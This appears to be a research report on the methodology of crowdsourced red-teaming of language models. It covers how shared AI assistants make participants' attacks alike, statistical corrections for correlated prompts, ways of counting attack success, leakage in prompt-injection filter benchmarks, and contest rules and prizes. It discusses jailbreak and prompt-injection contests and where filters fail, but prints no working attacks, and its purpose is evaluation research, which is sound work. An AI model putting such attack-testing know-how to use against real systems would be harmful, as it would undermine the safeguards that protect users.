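If every chatbot gives much the same answers, using several of them won't make attacks much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's models gave the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

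The models do repeat themselves, but these numbers overstate how much, because answers to the same request are similar even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make the answers more varied.

Neither team had human answers for comparison. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers in a small pilot but did not use them, because they suspected language models had written most of them.

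Of the 44 crowdsourcing researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use in their data, 14 named high similarity between workers' responses as a sign of it. This is weak evidence that AI causes similarity, because these researchers were using similarity to decide who had used AI.

### When AI help widens the search

Wan and Kalman (2025) argue in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that variety falls because everyone gets ideas produced by the same instruction. They repeated Doshi and Hauser's instruction 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then created ten personas with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots for each. Plots from the same persona had an average similarity of 87, while plots from different personas averaged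 83.

They then ran a smaller version of the story experiment, drawing the AI ideas at random from all 300 plots. Among the 97 stories they analysed, those written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without. Average similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with access to one idea and 90.2 with access to up to five. One analysis found that access to a single idea made the stories more varied (p = 0.019), but a more cautious one found no clear difference (p = 0.103).

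The sample is too small to establish a gain in variety, but the result is evidence against a loss as large as the one Doshi and Hauser measured. If one idea had again raised similarity by 0.87 points, a measured drop of half a point would have been unlikely. Other differences between the experiments, such as the newer model, may have contributed to the different results.

Asking a chatbot to be original seems to do less. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, including one that told the model to avoid what most models would say. The answers became more spread out by most embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. As in the ketchup example, the wording changed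 more clearly than the ideas did.

Switching models may add variety, depending on which ones people use. The least similar pairs of models in Jiang and colleagues' study had an average similarity of 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. Pairs at 0.82 probably offer much less variety.

AI translation can also widen the range of attacks by letting more people take part, such as Yoruba speakers, who may draw on associations that a chatbot might not suggest unprompted. None of these studies measured this effect, but it could outweigh some loss of variety in phrasing.

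An organiser who provides an AI tool can probably preserve more of the crowd's variety by varying the help between participants, either by giving each one a different persona or by having them write their own. Giving everyone the same creative persona would probably achieve little, because the plots in Wan and Kalman's study were much more alike within a persona than between personas.

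## What shared sources do to the counts and conclusions

Prompts from the same chatbot or forum post tend to succeed or fail together. An organiser who treats each one as separate evidence will be too confident about how often the model fails, and may also misjudge how many faults remain and how well a defence works.

### How much a thousand prompts are worth

In an illustrative contest, 50 people submit 20 prompts each, and the organiser wants to know how often such prompts work. Twenty prompts from one person usually reveal less than twenty from different people, because one person's prompts share that person's skill and habits. The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. For groups of equal size, it is

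$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same group. *ρ* is 0 if knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two always match. With *ρ* = 0.05, the 1,000 prompts count as 1,000/1.95, or about 513, independent prompts. If each person had sent 20 copies of a single prompt, and the copies always gave the same result, they would count as 50.

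A small correlation matters more in a large group. Suppose instead that 700 of the 1,000 prompts are independent and the other 300 came from one assistant and correlate at 0.05. The same reasoning gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000^2}{700 + 300(1 + 299 \times 0.05)} \approx 182$$

If 10% of the prompts work, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, compared with 1.9 for 1,000 independent prompts.

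The organiser would do better to discard the 300 prompts and keep the 700 independent ones than to take a simple average of all 1,000. The 300 provide only about as much information as 19 independent prompts, but a simple average gives them 30% of the weight. Giving each of the 300 about a sixteenth of the normal weight would raise the effective sample size from 700 to 719. To do this, the organiser has to know which prompts came from the assistant and assume that assistants' prompts work about as often on average as other people's.

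A correlation of 0.05 isn't extreme. At an average success rate of 10%, it means the success rate of a source's prompts typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points. No known study has measured this correlation for AI-assisted red-teaming, and it is hard to estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) analysed 277 test runs that reused some of the same recorded sessions. The best estimate made them worth about 95 independent runs, but the data were also compatible with no dependence, or with enough to make the runs worth only 37.

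Prompts written with different AI assistants may still not be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

Confidence intervals in contest reports can be too narrow if they treat attempts from shared sources as independent. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate against tool-using agents. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. If the contest's 464 participants had each made an equal share of those attempts, a correlation of just under 0.05 between the outcomes of each person's attempts would make the interval about three times as wide. Tool-using agents would still look clearly more vulnerable than coding agents (2.51%),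 but the smaller gap between coding agents and agents that operate a computer screen (3.13%) could be due to chance.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use a more general version of the formula. Their report for the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a given field. Ten variations on one technique count as roughly one jailbreak, because an attacker who doesn't find the technique won't find any of the ten. The researchers measure similarity by dividing the number of techniques two jailbreaks share by the number that appear in either. If each uses three techniques and they share two, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers knew which techniques each jailbreak used because they had assembled the jailbreaks from a list of 67, but crowdsourced prompts don't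 come labelled by technique.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Developers also want to know how many faults remain undiscovered. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggests borrowing capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, for flaws in software. Suppose two teams test a model independently. One finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 faults, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults, there must be 100:

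$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m_2} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults each team found, and $m_2$ is the number both found. The teams have found 58 different faults, so an estimated 42 remain.

If both teams get ideas from the same assistant and the overlap rises to 20, the estimated total falls to 40 × 30/20 = 60. The teams have then found 50 different faults, eight fewer than before, but the testing looks 83% complete instead of 58%. A small-sample correction that Geer recommends changes the two estimates only slightly, to about 97 and 60.

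Theodoro's experiments, in which the true count was known, show how large this error can be. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions by AI agents, and the task was to estimate how many were missing from the logs. An estimate from two logs that lost records in the same outages was 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. An estimate that compared those logs with a separate record of the system's final state had an interval that contained the true number in 269 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical problems. The estimate from the two dependent logs also had much narrower intervals, which made it look more precise even though it was less accurate.

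A method called Chao1 works with one crowd instead of two teams. It uses the number of distinct faults (*S*), the number seen exactly once (*f*₁) and the number seen exactly twice (*f*₂):

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If many faults have turned up only once, the crowd has probably missed others. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the same reasoning to estimate how much knowledge language models contain that hasn't yet appeared in their outputs.

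Suppose a crowd finds 50 distinct faults, 20 of them once and 10 twice. Chao1 estimates a total of 50 + 400/20 = 70. If participants then copy the prompts that found eight of the 20 faults seen once, 12 faults have now been found once and 18 twice, and the estimate falls to 50 + 144/36 = 54. The estimated number of undiscovered faults has dropped from 20 to 4, although nobody has found anything new.

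Organisers can avoid part of this problem by counting how many participants found each fault instead of how many submissions exposed it. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, describes Chao2, a version of the estimator that counts the samples in which each species appears. If each participant is a sample, resubmitting one's own prompts doesn't affect the estimate, but copying another participant's still does.

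Poor sorting can cause the opposite error. If a reviewer in the original example records ten rewordings of a well-known prompt as ten new faults, the counts rise to 60 apparent faults and 30 singles, and the Chao1 estimate is 105.

### What these estimates assume

Capture–recapture assumes that the set of faults stays fixed, that every fault is equally easy to find, and that the teams work independently. It also assumes that someone correctly identifies when two teams have found the same fault. Red-teaming can violate all of these assumptions.

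Developers may patch a model during a contest, or an organiser may replace it. Mulla and colleagues collected their Crucible data over 400 days, during which the model behind some puzzles changed. A fault that one team found in the old model may not exist in the new one.

Some faults are also much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy faults, each of which a team has a 60% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Two independent teams would each find 35 faults on average, with 18.5 in common, and the estimated total number of faults would be about 66 instead of 100. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) provides evidence that real faults differ in this way. In the Chromium and Firefox browsers' bug bounties, people rediscovered severe vulnerabilities more often than others.

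Geer reports an earlier suggestion to sort faults by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. In theory, this would give the right total here, but the two teams would have an average of only 0.5 hard faults in common. In many contests they would have none in common, and the formula would divide by zero. Chao's methods work better when difficulty is unequal because they estimate only a lower bound on the total.

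Teams' findings can also overlap too little. If an organiser assigns teams different kinds of harm, and they share only 4 faults instead of 12, the estimate rises from 100 to 300. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes a similar problem in counting citations. Authors tend to cite a result either by its label or by its name, so lists of the two kinds of citation overlap less than independent lists would. A prize for breaking a model first might also reduce overlap, if participants avoid faults that others have already reported.

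Theodoro cites a study that applied capture–recapture to security audits of language models, treating each audit approach as a separate capture. No known crowdsourced contest has published a capture–recapture estimate. Geer proposes at least three independent tests of the same target. With a third list, analysts can allow for some dependence between two of the lists, as Theodoro did with the two logs.

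*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the Kaplan–Meier method, from medical survival studies, to estimate the share of harmful tasks on which an agent has not yet failed after a given number of attack strategies. The method treats the tasks as independent. It estimates how quickly failures appear, not how many faults remain, and its results depend on which strategies people try. If the later strategies are rewordings of the first, the agent will look more robust than it is.

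A simpler approach is to plot the number of distinct faults against effort and see whether the curve levels off. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) did this for a catalogue of chants and found that new items kept appearing at a steady rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks also accumulated steadily, but they counted successes rather than distinct faults, so people reusing one good template would produce the same pattern. A curve of distinct faults can also mislead, because it may level off when the model has few faults left or when the participants' AI assistants stop producing new kinds of attack.

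### Repeats and the attack success rate

Repeated prompts can raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on whether they work. In another hypothetical contest, ten people each try ten different prompts, using eight strategies between them. Ten of the 100 prompts work, and they come from five people and four strategies. The table compares this result with two other versions of the contest. In the first, the five unsuccessful people each paste in someone else's working prompt ten times, and it works every time. In the second, one person's script also sends 400 variations on a strategy that has already failed.

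| | Successful attempts | Distinct prompts that worked | Strategies that worked | Participants who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people working alone | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| With pasted prompts | 60 of 150 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| With a script | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

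The model is equally vulnerable in all three cases. Counting distinct prompts removes the effect of exact copies but not of small variations. Counting strategies removes both effects if reviewers agree on what counts as a strategy. The participant figure shows whether success was widespread, though copying can inflate it. Organisers should report all four measures, because a gap between them can reveal repetition that a single rate would hide.

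On Crucible, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 48.8% of the puzzles they tried. One user made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts, and 55,201 were on one very hard puzzle. Leaving out that puzzle alone would raise the success rate per attempt to about 2.6%.

Dziemian and colleagues' results also depend on what is counted. Their success rate per attempt was 17 times as high against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) as against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). But participants got Gemini to carry out all 37 target behaviours and Opus to carry out 13, a ratio of less than three. The largest group of near-identical successes contained 63 attacks that worked in 21 scenarios, all from one person, so it could count as 63 successes or as one template.

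Counting a prompt as successful if it works at least once makes the result depend on how many times people try it. If a prompt has probability *p* of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that compared one method's best result in 392 tries with another method's single try. In 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama model 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, although the two studies used different judges.

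Newer data show the same effect without a change of settings. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested 313 harmful requests on a small Qwen model. The model failed in about 6% of responses at both 5 and 25 responses per request, but the number of requests with at least one failure rose from 36 to 57. Two contests can therefore report very different per-request failure rates for the same model if participants in one repeat their prompts more often.

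Organisers can also measure new findings directly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many unique, confirmed vulnerabilities were found per unit of time, how often they can be triggered again and how far they differ from known attacks.

### Copies in training and test data

Developers often train a defence, such as a filter that blocks malicious prompts, on some of a contest's submissions and test it on the rest. If copies of a prompt end up in both sets, the filter can score well by matching test prompts to ones it was trained on. Suppose a test set has 200 prompts, 60 of them near-copies of training prompts. A filter that catches all 60 and half of the other 140 scores 65%, but it would catch only 50% of new attacks.

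A random split is almost certain to separate some copies. If 40 people submit the same forum prompt and the developer randomly puts 80% of submissions in the training set, the chance that all 40 copies end up on the same side of the split is about 1 in 7,500.

In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers added test data to the training data of programs that look for flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test set raised the programs' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The researchers also found data leakage in 57% of the security papers they reviewed.

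Shared style can inflate a filter's test scores even when no prompts are copied. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained filters on 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. On new prompts from the same datasets, one filter had an AUC of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Fomin left each dataset out of training and tested the filter on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. A separate program identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a filter could learn what each dataset looks like instead of what makes a prompt malicious. If many of a contest's attacks came from one assistant, a filter might learn that assistant's style and miss attacks that people wrote themselves.

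Training a filter on an attack doesn't always help the filter catch it, though. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested PIGuard, a filter whose training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA, a public collection of prompt injections. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, another collection. Its training data also included 53 of a third collection's 62 attacks, but only as short, separate prompts. When Liu placed the third collection's attacks inside the data an agent reads, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Leakage therefore seems to inflate scores most when the whole test item resembles a training item.

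Developers can reduce the problem by keeping all prompts from one template, participant or assistant on the same side of the split. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) points out that two collections may share little wording and still contain paraphrases of the same jailbreak, so searching for exact copies isn't enough.

### When dependence does little harm

Shared sources hardly matter when the aim is to show that a fault exists, because one valid prompt is enough, wherever it came from. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it doesn't try to measure a rate. Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal new faults, but it can show how reliable an attack is, because models respond differently from one try to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many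 failed.

Comparisons between models can also remain useful when prompts are strongly dependent on each other, if every model receives the same prompts. An unusually strong batch written by an AI assistant would then raise every model's failure rate, and some of the distortion would cancel out. It wouldn't cancel fully if the batch happened to suit one model's weaknesses.

Showing that faults are rare requires much more independence among the prompts. If none of *n* independent prompts works, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A thousand independent failures would put the limit at 0.3%. If the thousand prompts gave only as much information as 182 independent ones, the limit would be roughly 1.6%.

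## What the rules allow, and what reduces undisclosed AI use

To correct for prompts that share a source, an organiser has to know which ones they are. Participants know, but may not say if the rules forbid AI help or leave them unsure whether it counts as cheating. The rules can therefore affect how honest people are about using AI as well as how much they use it.

### What contests and bounties allow

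Gray Swan's rules differ considerably between events. In 2025, its general rules barred participants from using automated tools, scripts or bots "to generate or submit jailbreaks". The rules for its *Agent Red Teaming* contest also required people to craft every entry by hand. In 2025, Gray Swan also held a small "Manual Only" contest at DEF CON 33, a hacker conference. But in the Proving Ground, its weekly practice arena, people can use AI tools to help craft attacks as long as they send each message themselves.

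| Event | Writing with AI | Sending by script | Sharing attacks with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | No | No | Not before the prizes are awarded |
| Agent Red Teaming | No: entries "crafted manually" | No | Not until 30 days after the event |
| DEF CON 33 | Unclear | No | Not until 30 days after the event |
| Proving Ground | Yes | No | Not until 30 days after the event |

The DEF CON entry is unclear because the rule mentions scripts, bots and "automated tooling" but not chatbots. Someone who asked a chatbot for ideas and then typed a prompt could reasonably have thought this was allowed. Even the phrase "crafted manually" leaves it unclear whether translation is allowed. Gray Swan promotes the Proving Ground as training for its prize contests, so people may learn to work with a chatbot there and then enter a contest that forbids it.

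The organisers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, cared more about copying than about tools. In an early version of the rules on AIcrowd, the site that hosted the contest, they let entrants use any "tool, IDE, or technique" but banned teams (the final contest allowed teams of up to four) and warned that they would check for similar submissions. Such a check could flag two strangers who had used the same chatbot, even though both had followed the rules. Prompt Labs' *Terms of Service for the “HackAPrompt” Competition* (2023) contain no clause on AI help, but they forbid materials that violate the terms of platforms such as OpenAI's. An entrant could have broken that rule by having a chatbot write attacks that its provider's terms prohibited.

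Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with a contest on indirect prompt injection and $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a person must operate each AI agent under test, and that Gray Swan bans anyone it catches ignoring an agent that misbehaves. A participant could follow this rule on supervising agents and still use a prompt that a model wrote.

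OpenAI selects who can take part in its bounties for biology jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions in a safety test. OpenAI invited red-teamers it had vetted, reviewed applications from others and required confidentiality. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI also seems to want outsiders to work with AI in some of its security testing. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that the company planned an "AI-powered security sprint" with outside researchers and raised its top bounty for security flaws to nearly $172,000.

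### Should organisers forbid AI help?

The main argument for allowing red-teamers to use AI is that real attackers have chatbots too, so a product tested without them may look safer than it is. Nasr and colleagues point out that people who attack computer systems routinely use automated tools, although they think human ingenuity still contributes most to new attacks.

A ban could also shut out people who need a model to translate their prompts, and organisers can't easily spare them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because an attack on an agent takes more technical skill to set up than fooling a chatbot did. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and an AI assistant that handled the technical set-up might help people like that keep competing.

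Finally, bans are hard to enforce. If half the participants secretly use a chatbot despite the ban and it helps them, the honest half are more likely to lose. The organiser also ends up with a dataset it wrongly describes as human-written.

The first argument for a ban is that a participant who pastes in a chatbot's draft is selling the organiser something it could have produced itself, probably for much less than the prize. Any organiser can run a language model, and Wallace and colleagues found that a general-purpose model's first attempt at an attack did about as well as the average contest entry.

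Organisers hire people to find what automated attacks miss. Nasr and colleagues' human participants broke 29 scenarios in which a fixed set of known attacks never worked. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page for prospective customers, advertises more than 23,000 people who "think differently than any internal team" and bring different cultures and ways of using language. Customers who pay for that variety have good reason to complain if they receive the output of three popular chatbots. NIST, the US standards agency, which worked with Gray Swan to analyse a contest, describes the difficulty of "efficiently covering the enormous space of possible natural language attacks". Covering that space is harder if many participants start from the same suggestions.

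A ban also protects comparisons between people and machines. OpenAI measured GPT-Red against human attacks from a Gray Swan contest. If contestants had secretly used models to write many of those attacks, OpenAI would partly have been comparing one model with another.

Which argument matters more depends on the purpose of the exercise. A company that wants to fix a product before release should probably allow AI help, since it needs to know about faults however people find them. An organiser building a human baseline or studying how people attack models has a much better reason to forbid it. The Proving Ground rule is a useful compromise for the first kind of exercise. Requiring people to send prompts by hand limits how many weak variations one person can submit, and organisers can check how a prompt was sent more directly than who wrote it. The rule doesn't stop people from submitting the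 same chatbot's ideas.

### An experiment in preventing AI use

On paid crowd platforms, whoever posts a task can include a rule about AI use in the instructions. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works. In July 2023, they randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of a task that asked them to summarise a medical abstract.

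The versions combined three sets of instructions with three page layouts. Some workers read only that the researchers expected good summaries and would inspect a few. Others got an indirect request to write "in your own words". A third group got a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

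As in the Mechanical Turk study of medical summaries, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written text. They then averaged its probabilities to estimate how much workers in each group had used AI:

| | Ordinary text | Text as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

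Each group had only about 80 people, so the individual figures are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first is 21.0% to 34.6%). The averages across rows and columns are more informative. On average, the direct request lowered estimated use by about 6 percentage points, the image by about 8, and the block on copying and pasting by about 7. The indirect request lowered it by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

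The researchers found no clear evidence that requests and obstacles strengthened or weakened each other's effects. Combining a direct request with either obstacle reduced AI use from 27.6% to about 16%, a fall of just over 40%. Because the direct request came with a warning about monitoring, the experiment doesn't show how much of the request's effect came from the warning.

The obstacles may have worked by reducing the time workers saved by using AI. The version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reports that people who admitted using AI spent 21.9% less time on the task than those who didn't. Among workers who faced an obstacle, the time saving was not statistically significant.

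The direct request also affected quality. Workers who received it kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms, such as those for the treatment and outcome. The researchers suggest that these workers avoided reusing phrases from the original. The measure favours summaries that stay close to the source, so it may exaggerate the loss. Red-teamers might likewise avoid formal or heavily structured prompts that would have worked, for fear that they would look AI-written.

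None of the measures made the summaries noticeably more varied. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written overlapped much more with each other than the rest did, with similarity scores of 45.6% and 27.1%. But estimated AI use fell by at most about 12 percentage points, which may have been too little to affect the whole collection. An organiser who wants varied attacks may therefore gain little from a ban that only some people obey.

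The obstacles would probably work less well now, and less well in red-teaming. Chatbots can read images, and browser agents can fill in a form without anyone copying text. A red-teamer can also describe a target behaviour to a chatbot in one sentence, whereas the workers had to give it a whole abstract. Blocking paste would stop red-teamers from reusing their own earlier attempts and remove pasting as evidence of AI use. A direct request is easy to include, but it had a modest effect on workers who would be paid anyway, and a large prize could make people more willing to ignore it.

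### What the prizes reward

Organisers can also make it less profitable to submit whatever a chatbot suggests. Suppose a contest has a $10,000 prize pool and 21 scenarios. Nine people get the same template from a chatbot, and it works in the same 20 scenarios for each of them. A tenth person finds a new strategy that works only in the remaining scenario.

| How the organiser divides the money | The nine with the template, in total | The person with the new strategy |
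|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 181 successes | $9,945 | $55 |
| Equally among the first success in each scenario | $9,524 | $476 |
| Equally among distinct strategies | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Many contests use something like the first scheme. In Agent Red Teaming, the ten people with the most breaks could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, ranks people in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by the number of tasks they complete and uses their success rate only to settle ties. In the Proving Ground, every break earns 10 points.

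Paying only for the first break saves the organiser from buying the same fault many times. But it also rewards speed, and a chatbot can draft an attack in seconds. Gray Swan avoided speed prizes at DEF CON for a different reason. People got the link from stickers handed out at the conference, so a race would have favoured whoever found a sticker first.

Instead, the company proposed four $250 prizes, for elegance, persuasion, creativity and the successful attack with the fewest tokens. The token count for the last prize includes the model's replies as well as the user's messages. Like the length penalty in Nasr and colleagues' contest, this prize may change how people use AI more than whether they use it.

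Judging people on their best submission removes most of the benefit of submitting many prompts, such as rewordings of the same attack. In HackAPrompt, only each competitor's best submission counted towards the final ranking. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account from a Georgetown research centre, describes a contest to find major flaws rather than one-off jailbreaks, with a grand prize for the best single submission.

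Prizes for new strategies fit the organiser's aims best, but they take the most work to run. Judges have to decide whether two attacks use the same strategy, and they need to know enough published attacks to recognise an old one. They may also give a prize to a chatbot's idea, which is a problem only if the organiser wanted human ideas. If there are only a few prizes, beginners may see little point in entering. No known experiment has compared how these schemes affect AI use or the variety of attacks.

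### How instructions change what people find

Instructions can influence an exercise even when they don't mention AI. After reviewing 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises for people and had a model adapt each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, which another model judged.

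The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the kind of harm. For harm to people's autonomy, the attack success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% with moderately specific ones and 22.7% with the most specific. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

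Attack success also varied with the style of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was lower when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1% compared with 18.7%), and medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't vary examples or definitions independently. Both were already present or absent in each of the five original texts, so another difference between the texts could be responsible.

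The attackers were models, so the study can't establish how people would respond to the same changes. It is more informative about AI-generated prompts, because a participant who pastes a contest's instructions into a chatbot is doing roughly what the researchers did. The model's first drafts didn't work, so the researchers had it revise them repeatedly using the targets' responses. This suggests that submitting a chatbot's first draft often won't win anything, though a stronger chatbot might do better.

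Worked examples could also make a crowd's attacks more alike. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples help by giving the attacker a pattern to imitate, so participants who see the same example may all imitate the same pattern. The study measured the attacks' success but not their variety, so this remains a guess. An organiser could reduce the risk by showing different examples to different people.

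The instructions should also state the rule on AI in specific terms. The instruction to write "in your own words" had little effect on workers in Veselovsky and colleagues' study. A contest could tell people that they may translate and brainstorm with a model but must write the final prompt themselves, or that they may use a model for everything except sending the prompt. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing an exercise's instructions with its results, which would also show readers what AI help the organiser allowed.

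### Disclosure and logged assistants

Asking people afterwards whether they used AI, with a promise not to punish them, produces some honest answers but misses many users. Veselovsky and colleagues told workers that they would still be paid and that their accounts wouldn't suffer. They also ran two strict checks for AI use, one for finishing implausibly fast and one for pasted text with blank lines that ChatGPT's website added. Only 11 of the 31 workers who failed these checks admitted using AI. Another 31 workers admitted it although neither the checks nor the classifier had flagged them.

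Asking workers not to use AI may make them less honest later about whether they used it. Among workers who saw ordinary text, 15.8% admitted using AI when they hadn't been asked to avoid it, compared with 3.0% after a direct request. The classifier's estimate of AI use fell much less, from 27.6% to 24.0%, so some of the drop in admissions was probably workers hiding their use. When the page blocked copying and pasting, however, admissions rose from 4.9% to 9.1% after the direct request, a difference that could be due to chance.

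A contest could instead allow AI help and ask about it with every submission. The form might ask whether participants used AI for translation or editing, for ideas, for drafting, or not at all. They would have less reason to lie if no answer could lose them a prize, especially if judges scored each attack before seeing the answer. The organiser could then give less weight to AI-generated prompts when estimating a failure rate, or check whether people working without AI had found different strategies. This approach seems more promising than a ban followed by an amnesty, but no known study has tested it in red-teaming.

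The organiser could also supply an AI assistant that records its suggestions and what the participant does with them. This log would be more detailed than a checkbox and wouldn't depend on the participant's memory. The organiser could choose a model that doesn't refuse to help with authorised attacks and vary its persona between participants.

Researchers have tested parts of this design. Deng and colleagues' persona tool and Chiu and colleagues' question-writing assistant both offered suggestions, but neither team studied whether this stopped people from secretly using other AI tools. To test that, an organiser could randomly assign participants to a ban, a disclosure form or a logged assistant, then compare hidden AI use and the number of distinct strategies in each group. The logged assistant would need to be about as good as the chatbots people already use, because in a prize contest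 anyone with a better one has a reason to keep using it privately.

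## Detecting copied and reworded prompts

Rules and disclosure forms depend on participants' honesty, so organisers also compare submissions with each other. Four tests are common. The strictest matches only identical text, and the loosest matches prompts that share an approach. Looser tests catch more rewording but also flag more people who never saw each other's work.

Suppose two people testing a film-review chatbot enter "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great". These harmless sentences come from *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a guide to Sentence Transformers, a free software library for comparing texts.

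| Test | What it compares | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The whole text | No match |
| Word overlap | Single words | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Word overlap | Three-word sequences | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Embedding similarity | Approximate meaning | 0.89 |
| Strategy matching | Labels for the approach | 1.00 (both are plain praise) |

### Exact matching

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do. The organiser computes a code for each new prompt and checks whether that code has appeared before. This takes very little computation because the prompts don't have to be compared in pairs.

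Changing one character changes the code, so organisers often normalise the text first, which means removing differences that shouldn't count. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of harmful instruction packages for AI agents, standardises line endings, strips spaces from the ends of lines and shortens runs of blank lines. These steps merged only 23 more records after exact matching had removed 852, about 10% of the total.

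An organiser could go further by ignoring capitals and punctuation, which would catch someone who resubmits "sleeping horse in ketchup" with a full stop added. But an adversarial prompt can work because of its unusual capitals or spacing, so two prompts that differ only in these ways may be different attacks. It is safer to normalise a copy for the comparison and keep the original.

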